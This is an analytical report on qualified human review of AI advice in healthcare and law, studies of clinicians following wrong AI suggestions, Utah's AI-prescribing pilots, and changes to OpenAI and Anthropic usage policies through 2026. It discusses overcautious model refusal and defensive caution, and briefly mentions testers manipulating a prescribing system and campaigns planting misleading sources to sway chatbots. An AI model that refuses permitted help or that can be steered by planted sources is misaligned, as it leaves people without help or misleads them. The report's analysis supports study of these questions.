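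Delay can also be dangerous. A patient who reports crushing chest pain at night shouldn't have to wait for the morning shift to review a reply. Baracaldo describes "break-the-glass" rules in healthcare, which let emergency doctors open charts they normally can't access. A clinic could make a similar exception by having its software send a fixed message, which a clinician has written in advance, telling the patient to call an ambulance.

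Equipment needs controls outside the model for the same reason. If a model sends a drug pump a command for 50 millilitres an hour and the pump's own controller limits the rate to 5, the patient gets no more than 5. Anthropic also requires the pump to stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to the company's services.

### How many errors get through

The benefit of review depends mostly on how many errors the reviewer catches. If a system produces N outputs with an error rate of e, and the reviewer corrects a share c of the errors, then N·e·(1−c) errors remain. Reviewers also sometimes replace a correct output with a wrong one. If they do this to a share w of the correct outputs, they add N·(1−e)·w errors.

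As an illustration, take 1,000 outputs with an error rate of 5 per cent. Without review, 50 are wrong.

| Share of errors caught | Errors left if no correct output is overturned | Errors left if 2% of correct outputs are overturned |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 29 |
| 40% | 30 | 49 |

In the worst of these cases, the clinic pays for 1,000 reviews and has one fewer error. But the formula counts all errors equally, so it undervalues a nurse who overlooks clumsy wording but always notices a tenfold overdose.

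Few operators are likely to know what share of errors their reviewers catch. A clinic could estimate this by adding drafts with known errors to the review queue and counting how many the nurses correct, as long as the software prevents those drafts from reaching patients.

### Doctors who follow wrong advice

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They could change their answers after seeing those of CORA, an AI system that cited guidelines, textbooks or case reports. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The doctors corrected 110 mistakes but also changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones.

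The published counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. In 48 of these, the doctor had already answered correctly, and kept the correct answer in 31. In the other 44, the doctor had also been wrong, and did not find the right answer in any of them. Doctors therefore caught 31 of CORA's 92 errors, a catch rate of about 34 per cent.

Citations made wrong answers more persuasive. When doctors thought none of the sources supported CORA's wrong answer, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one source did support it, they kept their correct answer in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, but they suggest that an operator can't make review reliable just by showing the reviewer sources.

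The study's results may not apply to a clinic's review queue, because the doctors committed to an answer before they saw CORA's. A nurse with a queue of drafts sees the model's answer first and may find it harder to think of another. The study also had no randomised control group, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look at the question.

The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found an even larger effect. The researchers showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. Among very experienced radiologists it fell from 82.3 to 45.5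 per cent. The experiment shows that a senior reviewer can be misled, but its figures are a poor guide to everyday practice. Real products may not be wrong this often, and a radiologist who noticed frequent errors might become more careful.

Other studies point in the same direction:

- *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice pushed diagnostic accuracy below what they achieved without AI. It also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agreed with wrong output more often.
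- *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a randomised simulation in breast imaging with 20 residents. More training strongly protected them against following the AI uncritically (an odds ratio of 0.09), though the sample was small.
- In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning didn't solve the problem.

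The first two support Anthropic's requirement that the reviewer know the field. A requirement for only "a human" would allow reviewers who don't know the field, and they seem most likely to agree with a wrong answer.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports some evidence to the contrary, from a randomised trial with real patients, some of whom used a chatbot before seeing a specialist. To check whether doctors were adopting the chatbot's assessments, the researchers compared the notes of doctors who had its help with those of doctors who didn't, and found them almost indistinguishable. This is reassuring about doctors who examine the patient themselves, but less so about a nurse who has only a draft and a record to go on. The comparison also didn't measure how many of the chatbot's errors the doctors caught.

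### Lawyers who sign invented citations

Lawyers keep filing briefs that cite cases invented by AI, even though checking whether a case exists is much easier than diagnosing a rash. A lawyer who files a brief also normally has the training, the licence and the authority to change the text, and is responsible for it.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with material fabricated by AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 in late December 2025. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, reported that the total had reached 2,184 by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States.

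Most of the American cases, 885 of them, involved people representing themselves, so they provide no evidence about qualified review. Another 587 involved lawyers, of which Vaquill counted 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from roughly the first nine months of 2026.

These figures don't give a failure rate, since nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI and checked properly. Some of the growth probably reflects wider use of AI and judges who now know what to look for. The database can also miss invented citations that no court noticed. Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 lawyer cases. Still, the count shows that a licence and personal responsibility don't ensure that a lawyer checks the work.

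Sometimes several qualified people fail to catch AI errors. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports on a Delaware case in which three lawyers broke professional rules over a brief with AI-generated authorities. The local lawyer said he had received the brief at the last minute, but took responsibility for the errors. The judge fined only the other two. Charlotin lists both a prosecutor and a judge as having used AI in a Georgia case from May 2026, in which the state's supreme court vacated the trial court's order.

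People who buy specialist software still need to check its output. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, who found that legal research tools that retrieve real documents still hallucinated 17 to 33 per cent of the time. Newer tools may do better, but Vaquill found products sold to lawyers among the tools named in the database.

Courts and bar associations have issued standing orders and ethics opinions and offered courses on using AI, but Pfefferkorn, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, notes that errors in AI-assisted court filings have persisted. Florida has gone further by requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately.

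In the experiments, doctors considered a wrong answer and found it convincing, whereas a lawyer who cites a case that doesn't exist has probably never tried to open it. Software could prevent many of these citations by blocking the release of a brief until it has found every cited case in a legal database. It would be less useful against another error in Charlotin's list, misrepresenting a real case, because a lawyer would still have to read the case to catch the error.

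### When the AI outscores the reviewer

Qualified review is based on the assumption that the reviewer can improve on the model's output. A study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026 casts doubt on this assumption. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the results for MAI-DxO, a system that works through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. The system found the expected diagnosis in 83 per cent of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that doctors scored 36 per cent with textbooks and online references, and 22 per cent without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and doctors scored 47 per cent.

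If one of these doctors reviewed MAI-DxO's diagnoses and replaced each one she disagreed with, the final diagnoses would be her own, and about 36 per cent would be right. If she approved them all, 83 per cent would be right, but her review would only have added delay. To improve the result, she would have to recognise which of the AI's diagnoses were likely to be wrong.

A reviewer has to be more careful about overruling a model as the model gets better. Under the earlier formula, review reduces errors only when e·c is greater than (1−e)·w. With an error rate of 17 per cent, a doctor who corrected 40 per cent of the errors would fix 68 cases in every 1,000, but overturning about 8 per cent of the correct diagnoses would cancel out this benefit. If the error rate fell to 1 per cent, she would fix only 4 cases in every 1,000, and overturning 0.4 per cent of the correct diagnoses would cancel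 that out.

The dermatology study shows that this can happen. Chanda and colleagues' counts imply that CORA gave 644 correct answers and that the doctors still got 67 of those cases wrong, mostly because they kept their own mistaken answer. They also missed 61 of CORA's errors, which left 128 wrong answers, compared with 92 if they had accepted everything CORA suggested. CORA helped the doctors, but their final answers on these questions were less accurate than CORA's suggestions. The comparison may overstate CORA's accuracy, because the questions came from public benchmarks that may have been in the underlying model's training data.

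Randomised trials also provide little evidence that a doctor and an AI together will do better than the AI alone. According to *AI Consilium*, Goh and colleagues found that doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks than doctors without it, but took longer and didn't clearly outperform GPT-4 by itself. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second, but the combination again showed no automatic advantage over the AI alone.

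Dropping review on this evidence would be premature. Microsoft compared its system with individual generalists, without specialist teams, and did not measure what happened to patients. In simulated cases, someone has also already gathered and written down the facts. A nurse may know that a patient often forgets her tablets, which would explain a high blood pressure reading better than too low a dose would. A reviewer can also be useful without being better than the model at diagnosis. For example, a pharmacist can notice that a prescription conflicts with a recorded allergy without knowing whether the diagnosis is right.

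For hard diagnoses, a general instruction to "review the output" may do little good, and could do harm if doctors overrule the model too freely. Reviewers would probably help more if operators asked them to check specific details that the model may not have, such as the patient's allergies, other medicines and wishes. Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston that will compare MAI-DxO's assessments of real patients with doctors' independent assessments.

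### Utah's acne pilot

Utah is testing whether review can safely decrease as a system builds a record. In October 2026 the state approved a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions from a short list of topical treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect. Then, until the 500th patient, a doctor reviews the decisions afterwards. After that, a doctor checks a weekly sample.

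The first stage can reveal common errors but not rare ones. If the AI made a serious mistake with one patient in 200, the chance that none of the first 100 patients experienced it would be 61 per cent. The chance would fall to 8 per cent by the 500th patient, but doctors would still have to recognise the mistake.

In the second stage, a doctor can still contact the patient and change the prescription, but the patient may already have used the cream. This is easier to accept for a mild skin treatment than for a heart drug. The third stage serves mainly to monitor the system. For illustration, if doctors checked one prescription in ten and caught 80 per cent of the errors in that sample, they would catch 8 per cent of all errors. Such checks can show that the AI is getting worse, but they do not protect most of the patients it harms.

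A company that ran the second or third stage on Claude would break Anthropic's stricter usage policy even with Utah's approval, because patients would receive prescriptions that nobody had yet reviewed. The company would need Anthropic to change the rule or grant an exception.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which runs for 12 months, also forbids Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the AI's output. Nolla must show the state those terms before launch. Many developers' terms, by contrast, tell users not to rely on the output. Liability gives Nolla a financial reason to catch errors even after the state stops requiring a doctor to look at each prescription.

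An earlier Utah pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions, shows how contentious this can be. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a plan for doctors to review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. In 2026 the state's medical licensing board called for the pilot's suspension. Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) reported that a doctor was still reviewing every refill. According to News From The States, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, although outside testers had found potential vulnerabilities when users tried to manipulate the system. The lack of reported serious incidents at that stage is partly due to the doctors' review, so to judge the AI, the state would need to know how often the doctors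 changed its decisions and whether they were right to.

### What disclosure can achieve

Disclosure prevents harm only if people act on it. For example, a patient who learns that AI helped write the advice she was given might ask a pharmacist about the dose, or ask whether a nurse has read the advice.

The experiments with doctors give some reason to doubt that disclosure protects patients. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study believed the suggestions came from an AI product, and most of them still followed the wrong ones. The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study also knew they were looking at an AI's answer. If knowing the source doesn't protect specialists, it seems unlikely to do much for a patient without the medical training to check the answer.

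This evidence is indirect, however. Neither experiment included a group that didn't know about the AI, so they can't show how much difference knowing made. Patients may also react differently from doctors. Some might become more careful, while others might distrust AI enough to ignore sound advice that a nurse has already approved. A proper test would give the same mixture of right and wrong advice to people who know about the AI and people who don't, then compare what they do.

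Disclosure may be more useful for decisions than for advice, because someone who has lost out from a decision already has a reason to object. For example, an insurer might approve 8 physiotherapy sessions for a patient whose doctor ordered 12. If the insurer's letter mentions AI, the patient can ask whether a qualified person reviewed her case and what they looked at. Anthropic's policy requires the insurer to carry out that review, but not to answer her question.

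## How the lists of restricted uses have changed since 2021

In 2021, a company needed OpenAI's approval to build a product on its models. Most companies can now start without approval, under published rules that OpenAI and Anthropic revise about once a year. Both have added some restrictions and dropped others. They describe many of their revisions as clarifications, including some that changed what a clinic or an employer may do.

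### From approval to monitoring

The changelog at the end of OpenAI's usage policies goes back to February 2021, when the company made clear that developers could not use its models to build tweet or Instagram generators. In March it added detailed case-by-case requirements. By November its guidelines listed uses the company almost always approved and others it disallowed.

In 2022, OpenAI stopped requiring advance approval for applications. From 25 October, developers still had to submit their applications but no longer had to wait for an answer, as long as they complied with the policies. From 9 November, three weeks before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI no longer required developers to register applications and relied on automated and manual monitoring to find violations.

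A developer that reviews applications can ask a clinic who will check its chatbot's advice before patients see it, which a developer usually can't tell from monitoring conversations alone. But a clinic could stop having a nurse check the advice a week after OpenAI approved the chatbot, and harmless products had to wait for approval along with dangerous ones.

OpenAI still requires a few kinds of customer to get its approval, but a clinic offering a symptom checker is not one of them. Its October 2025 policy required approval for national security and intelligence work, and the October 2026 revision added law enforcement and platforms that give other companies direct access to OpenAI's models.

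### OpenAI's rules on professional advice

In February 2023, OpenAI merged its policies on use cases and content. The combined policy banned tailored legal or financial advice unless a qualified person reviewed it. It was stricter on medicine. It banned telling people whether they had a health condition or how to treat one, with no exception for review by a doctor. Read literally, it barred a hospital from using the model to write a letter telling a patient she had shingles, even if her doctor reviewed it.

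The 2023 policy also required consumer products in medicine, finance, law and news to carry a disclaimer telling users that the product used AI and that AI had limitations.

OpenAI said it restricted legal advice because its models were "not fine-tuned" to provide it, according to a note by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard for businesses using ChatGPT. On that reasoning, the restriction could end once OpenAI had trained a model for legal work. OpenAI's later rule depends on whether the advice requires a licence, so a better model doesn't remove the restriction.

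*OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* (Bai, 2024) reports that OpenAI split its policy into three lists in January 2024. A "universal" list restated the existing restrictions with more examples. Developers had additional rules. For example, they could not ask end users for sensitive identifiers or take actions for them without authorisation. Klyman's survey found that OpenAI's policy still restricted medical, legal and financial advice in April 2024.

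In October 2025, OpenAI merged the lists into a single policy for all its products. Anyone providing tailored advice that required a licence now needed "appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". This was stricter than the 2023 policy in one way, because a qualified person without a licence was no longer enough. In other ways it was looser:

- A hospital could give medical advice if a licensed professional was involved.
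- "Involvement" is vaguer than "reviewing the information". An operator could argue that a doctor who helped design a chatbot was involved in its advice, even if she never read its answers.
- Financial advice that anyone may give without a licence, such as help with a family's budget, fell outside the rule.
- The policy no longer required a disclaimer on consumer products.

The October 2026 revision limited the advice rule to people who build or offer tools for others, and banned claims that the AI holds professional credentials. It also changed high-stakes "decisions" to "actions".

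### The October 2025 misunderstanding

Many people took the October 2025 policy to mean that ChatGPT would stop answering medical and legal questions. Law360's *OpenAI Sets Policy Against Legal, Medical Advice* reported that individuals could not use OpenAI's products to provide any legal or medical advice, but left out the exception for advice involving a licensed professional. Qalampir.uz's *ChatGPT no longer provides legal or medical advice* reported that OpenAI had prohibited users from even seeking such advice. It also said ChatGPT would no longer advise on migration and would restrict its guidance on housing, employment and insurance. Those subjects come from a different rule that requires human review when someone automates a high-stakes decision.

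OpenAI's Karan Singhal replied on X on 3 November. According to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice*, he called the claim "Not true" and wrote that "this is not a new change to our terms". He added that ChatGPT had never been a substitute for professional advice but would continue to help people understand legal and health information.

OpenAI had restricted tailored legal advice since at least February 2023, so Singhal was right that the principle was old. But the wording had changed, and so had some details, such as who could review the advice. At least part of the new wording was online a month before Singhal had to explain it. A printout of OpenAI's policy from 3 October 2025 already contains the list of high-stakes areas that appears in the version dated 29 October.

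Some lawyers made the same mistake. Bloomberg Government reported that they had "prematurely and inaccurately" celebrated a complete ban on legal advice, although ChatGPT would still draft a contract for anyone who asked. Six weeks after Singhal's reply, KJK's *ChatGPT Restrictions Explained* (2025) still said in its headline that OpenAI "Bans Personalized Professional Advice". FindLaw saw a sign of greater safety and control in the policy's introduction, where OpenAI had replaced a line about users' "flexibility" with one about "a reasonable bar for acceptable use". This is weak evidence of a stricter policy, because the introduction doesn't prohibit any uses.

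The rule was easy to misread because it prohibited the "provision" of advice without specifying the provider. If ChatGPT tells a man that his mole looks harmless, it seems natural to say that ChatGPT has provided medical advice. Usage policies are addressed to people, so the rule must have meant advice provided by a person or business, but someone who saw only a screenshot of that line could not have known this.

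The 2026 wording removes the ambiguity, but OpenAI hasn't said whether the misunderstanding prompted the change. Its changelog entry for October 2026 doesn't mention professional advice, so an operator who read only the changelog could miss the new wording.

### Anthropic's high-risk list

Anthropic's policy has had five versions since September 2023, according to the version history Rijo describes. The first listed prohibited uses and prohibited business cases separately. Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024) announced that from 6 June the company would replace these lists with one set of standards for all users and add requirements for high-risk uses. Anthropic's reason was that some decisions have significant consequences for individuals and require specialised expertise.

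Anthropic's June 2024 policy listed seven high-risk categories: legal, healthcare, insurance, finance, employment and housing, academic testing and admissions, and automatically published media content. A qualified professional had to review advice or decisions that directly affected individuals, and the business had to tell its customers or end users that it was using Anthropic's services.

When Anthropic announced its September 2025 changes, it explained that these requirements applied only to "consumer-facing" output and not to dealings between businesses. This changed little for advice, because the 2024 policy had already limited mandatory review to material for consumers or the general public and to decisions about an individual. But the announcement made it less clear whether the requirements still covered decisions about people such as job applicants. An employer that uses Claude to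 rank applicants is making decisions about individuals, so the 2024 policy required a qualified professional to review those decisions. The applicants never see the ranking and are not the employer's customers, so in 2025 the employer could reasonably conclude that the requirement no longer applied. The 2026 policy removed this doubt by naming the ranking of candidates.

The move from seven categories to 11 in November 2026 looks like a bigger expansion than it was. Anthropic split four of the old categories in two:

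- Legal became legal advice, and legal status and adjudication.
- Healthcare became medical advice and healthcare access.
- Finance became finance and credit.
- Employment and housing became separate areas.

Insurance and education remained on the list, and media content disappeared. The remaining category of the eleven, public benefits and services, has no obvious predecessor, although a decision about someone's benefits could have counted as one "with legal implications" under the old legal category.

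The descriptions of the categories changed more than their headings. In 2024, the healthcare category included any integration "affecting healthcare decisions", which could describe software that forecasts how many beds a hospital will need. The 2026 policy defines the category more narrowly and exempts such forecasts. The education category now includes decisions to suspend or expel students, but not the work of agencies that accredit schools, which the 2024 policy listed.

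Three smaller changes affect how a clinic organises its reviews. In 2024 the reviewer had to be a "qualified professional in that field", but Anthropic now accepts relevant experience where the law requires no licence. Disclosure was required to "customers or end users" and is now required to the individual who receives the advice or is the subject of the decision, which adds people such as rejected job applicants. The 2024 policy made the business responsible for the accuracy of the advice, but the current version makes the reviewer responsible, which a nurse who approves messages for a clinic may not know.

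Anthropic's wording in 2024 was clearly aimed at organisations. The announcement described requirements for "organizations", and the policy referred to "your business". The current version refers more broadly to "anyone who uses our products", so it is unclear whether a woman who asks Claude about her own blood test needs a qualified reviewer.

The rules for physical equipment were new in 2026. They cover devices that act on the body, such as drug pumps, as well as machines that move through spaces where people may be, machines that could crush or strike someone, equipment that handles hazardous energy or materials, safety systems such as fire suppression, and industrial processes. The 2024 policy had no specific rule for a hospital that used Claude to steer a delivery robot through its corridors. The hospital now needs a qualified person who can watch the robot and stop it.

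### Restrictions that disappeared

Anthropic removed its restrictions on political work in two stages. The 2024 policy banned lobbying and any promotion of a candidate, party or issue, so a patients' group could not use Claude to write to legislators asking them to fund a new drug. In September 2025 Anthropic dropped the broad ban but, according to Rijo, still prohibited "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". It dropped that rule in November 2026. The patients' group may now use Claude to write one letter to retired nurses and another to young parents, if it deceives nobody. A separate ban on tracking people's online activities without their consent still limits how the group can collect the data.

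OpenAI, by contrast, banned political campaigning and lobbying in its 2023 policy and still does in the current version.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both relaxed their rules on news. OpenAI's 2023 policy required disclaimers on consumer products that generated or summarised news, but its October 2025 policy did not. Anthropic took automatically published content off its high-risk list in 2026, so a professional no longer has to review it.

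OpenAI's early ban on tweet generators is also gone. The current policy bans spam and impersonation but not the writing of social media posts.

### New rules, clarifications and relaxations

One way to classify a revision is to apply the old and new policies to a particular use. If the old policy allowed the use and the new one forbids it or adds a condition, the revision is a new restriction. If the old policy forbade the use or set conditions on it and the new one allows it unconditionally, the revision is a relaxation. If both policies give the same result, the revision is a clarification. A single revision can fall into different categories for different uses.

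| Change | Type | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ends approval and registration, October–November 2022 | Relaxation | Developers can launch without permission |
| Anthropic introduces high-risk requirements, June 2024 | New restriction | Businesses need qualified review and disclosure for seven categories |
| OpenAI requires a "licensed professional", October 2025 | Clarification for most legal advice; relaxation for medicine compared with 2023 | Medical advice becomes acceptable with a professional's involvement |
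| Anthropic limits high-risk requirements to consumer-facing output, September 2025 | Clarification for advice between businesses; arguably a relaxation for internal decisions | Employers could conclude that internal ranking of applicants no longer needed review |
| OpenAI changes "decisions" to "actions", October 2026 | New restriction | Submitting a form or moving money can require human review |
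| OpenAI bans claims that AI holds credentials, October 2026 | New restriction, though its ban on deceit probably already covered most cases | An app can't call its chatbot a doctor |
| Anthropic defines 11 high-risk areas, November 2026 | Mostly clarification; a new restriction for some internal decisions | Employers must review rankings of applicants |
| Anthropic adds rules for physical equipment, November 2026 | New restriction | Operators need a person who can stop the machine, and independent limits |
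| Anthropic drops automated media content and personalised campaign targeting, November 2026 | Relaxation | Publishers and campaigns can do more without review |

The companies' own descriptions of these changes are less reliable. Anthropic called its 2025 limit to consumer-facing uses a clarification, and Cornelißen notes that Anthropic says the high-risk duties did not change in 2026 either. It is hard to see how both claims could be true for the employer ranking 200 applicants. OpenAI's changelog also lists the high-stakes requirements of October 2026 as a clarification, although "actions" includes steps that few people would have called decisions.

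Calling a change a clarification matters to operators because it implies that the rule already applied. Suppose a lender learns in October 2026 that the policy requires it to tell rejected borrowers about its use of AI. If the rule is new, the lender has until the effective date to comply, but if it is a clarification, the lender may have been violating the policy for two years. A company may also prefer the word because it suggests neither a new burden for customers nor a retreat on safety.

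The companies give about a month's notice of rules that are really new. Anthropic allowed 27 days in 2024, 31 in 2025 and 35 in 2026, and OpenAI allowed 30 days for its October 2026 revision. A month is enough time to add a line about AI to a letter, but a clinic that has to recruit a nurse and build an approval queue would probably need longer, and might have to switch off part of its chatbot in the meantime.

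### Why the companies revise their policies

The simplest reason the lists changed is that models gained new capabilities. OpenAI updated its guidelines for code generation in August 2021, and Anthropic attributed its 2026 update partly to Claude's "longer, more independent work". Rules about who can stop a robot are useful only once customers can connect a model to one.

Developers also change their rules in response to misuse they have seen. In 2026 Anthropic reported that state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and invented news sites. The company had already banned this, but the relevant rules were scattered across the sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. It collected them in a new section, which also covers attempts to influence search engines and AI systems by planting misleading sources.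 For example, a seller of a worthless supplement would break this rule by creating ten supposedly independent websites that praised it, in the hope that chatbots would repeat the praise.

This kind of evidence is mostly about deliberate misuse, which is easier to detect than harm from wrong advice given in good faith. Neither the 2024 nor the 2025 announcement of Anthropic's changes mentions a case of such harm. The company justified its high-risk requirements by the seriousness of the decisions involved. That is a sensible reason to be careful, but it doesn't show which uses cause the most harm.

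The influence of law is harder to establish. OpenAI revised its policy on 29 January 2025 to clarify "prohibitions under applicable laws", without naming the laws. Four days later, the European Union's AI Act began to ban certain uses, including inferring people's emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. OpenAI's October 2025 policy contains almost the same rule with the same exceptions, so the Act is a likely source.

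The connection is weaker for professional advice. Baker Donelson points out that a 2025 Illinois law prohibits therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides the service, and that this closely matches OpenAI's and Anthropic's revised policies. But OpenAI had restricted medical advice in 2023 and Anthropic in 2024, so the law can't explain why they first adopted these rules, though it may have affected the later wording.

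Customers' complaints led directly to one relaxation. In 2025 Anthropic acknowledged that its broad ban on political content had hindered policy research, civic education and political writing, and replaced it with rules against deception and targeting. Its growing business market also influenced the policy. When Anthropic limited its requirement for a qualified reviewer to consumer-facing uses that year, it cited the spread of Claude "across enterprise use cases". The narrower rule benefited businesses that had to pay for a reviewer, but the people affected by their decisions may not have known there was a rule to defend.

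Government pressure does not always change a policy. According to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 27 February 2026, after the company refused to remove its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), reports that a federal court in California found one designation unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but that in September an appeals court upheld a parallel designation made under a different law. Anthropic's policy of November 2026 still prohibits tracking people without their consent, and its weapons section now explicitly includes software for targeting and fire control. The company has also kept an exception for certain government customers that dates from at least June 2024.

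## How far models' answers follow the policy

Rewriting a usage policy does not change how a model answers. When OpenAI rewrote its policies in October 2025, it insisted that ChatGPT's behaviour had stayed the same, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same*. To change the answers, a developer has to retrain the model, give it new instructions or filter its output.

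The answers matter most to people who ask about their own health or legal problems. The rules on professional review probably don't cover these users, so cautious answers from the model may be their only safeguard.

### How a rule for people becomes a habit of the model

A developer that wants its model to explain blood test results without diagnosing the person who sent them relies mostly on training. Staff write or choose examples of good answers, and the developer trains the model to produce similar ones. People or other models then score many more answers, and further training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. The model learns a tendency rather than a firm rule, so it may explain an iron result without a diagnosis but still offer one when someone asks about copper. If confident answers get higher scores, the further training can also weaken the caution that the examples taught.

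Guidelines such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude set out what counts as a good answer. Operators add their own instructions in the system prompt, which can make a clinic's chatbot more or less cautious than the developer intended.

Finally, the developer or operator can run a filter that checks each answer and blocks some. Filters work best when the words themselves reveal the problem, as with instructions for making a weapon. A filter can detect a dose in an answer, but it usually can't detect that the dose is wrong for a patient with weak kidneys.

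None of these methods can ensure that a nurse reads the model's reply. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) acknowledges that a model behind an operator's product has "no way of knowing" whether there is a separate end user or what that person sees. A model that refused to state any dose until it could confirm that someone would review its reply would be no help with dosing questions, even to a clinic whose nurses check every message.

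### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

The Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. Its "root" rules, which are mostly prohibitions, rank highest, and nobody can override them. Rules that only OpenAI can change come next, then instructions from operators (whom OpenAI calls "developers"), then instructions from users, and finally guidelines that context can override even without an explicit instruction.

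An early 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec included the rule "Provide information without giving regulated advice", which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists at the operators' level in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the April 2025 version as telling models to give information but not definitive advice, and to include disclaimers that direct people to licensed professionals. In conversations about mental health, models were not to diagnose anyone or recommend specific treatments.

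These guidelines were stricter than the usage policy for a woman asking about her own rash. The policy doesn't seem to restrict her at all, but the Spec told the model to stop short of definitive advice. For operators, the usage policy was stricter. An operator can explicitly override a rule at its own level, so a clinic could tell the model to recommend doses, and a model that followed the Spec would do so. The usage policy would still require the clinic to involve a licensed professional. A clinic with a doctor on duty needs to be able to override the rule, but this means the model's caution doesn't protect patients if a clinic skips the review.

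On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Two of them apply to advice. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises facilitating human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and acting with care as including following professional norms. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged. On his reading, OpenAI wants the model to warn people who are about to make a mistake but leave the decision to them. If a patient wanted to stop taking her blood-pressure tablets, the model would explain the risks and ask what was bothering her about the drug rather than refuse to discuss it.

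Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's constitution gives more weight to Claude's character than to rules. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic hoped that Claude would give frank advice that fits the person's situation and comes from care, not defensive caution. Under Anthropic's usage policy, fitting the advice to the person also makes it high-risk. Chen and colleagues note that Anthropic has also said Claude is designed to acknowledge uncertainty, include disclaimers where the context calls for them and direct people to health professionals for personalised guidance. These aims can conflict. A woman who asks whether her ferritin result explains her tiredness could get a frank answer, a referral or both, and Anthropic's published statements would give some support to each.

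Caution also serves the developer's interests. The October 2025 Spec's goals included protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm as well as preventing serious harm to users. A referral to a doctor can serve both goals, but a patient can't tell from the answer which one prompted it.

### Why a model may answer what a clinic may not automate

A medical encyclopaedia can print the usual dose of a drug, but a clinic can't use the encyclopaedia in place of a doctor. For similar reasons, a policy can let a model answer a question while forbidding an operator to build an unsupervised service on the same answer.

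Someone asking for herself has chosen to ask a machine, knows her own circumstances and can ignore the reply. A patient using a clinic's chatbot may reasonably assume that someone there has checked it. Any mistake the chatbot makes also reaches every patient who asks the same thing. The clinic earns money from the service, so it can more easily pay for a reviewer than the patient can. If the model refused to answer instead, it would withhold help from patients at home and from clinics that do everything properly.

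This reasoning is weaker when the operator adds almost nothing. Suppose a start-up puts its own logo on a chat window and passes every question to an OpenAI model unchanged. Under OpenAI's usage policy, the start-up must involve a licensed professional if the answers amount to advice that requires a licence. Someone who types the same question into ChatGPT may get the same answer with no professional involved, and a wrong answer would do them the same harm.

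A usage policy is an even weaker safeguard when the developer runs the service. OpenAI offers ChatGPT Health to the public, and Anthropic lets people connect their health apps to Claude. The companies' usage policies bind only their customers, so neither policy requires the company itself to have a nurse check the model's answers before a patient sees them. OpenAI's terms exclude diagnosis and treatment, but a person who connects her medical records to a chatbot probably wants to know what they mean for her.

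OpenAI also sells medical tools to other businesses. On 24 November 2026 it released healthcare versions of its models, which can search a dedicated index of medical evidence and cite what they find, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). OpenAI cautions that these models do not replace professional medical judgment, so an operator who wants to use them to give patients tailored advice still has to supply a professional. Citations do not remove that need, because the dermatologists in Chanda and colleagues' study followed wrong answers more often when a source seemed to support them.

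Agents further weaken the distinction between giving an answer and taking an action. When a model explains how people usually taper off a drug, the patient still has to decide what to do, but if she has given the model access to her pharmacy account, it can also cancel the prescription in the same conversation.

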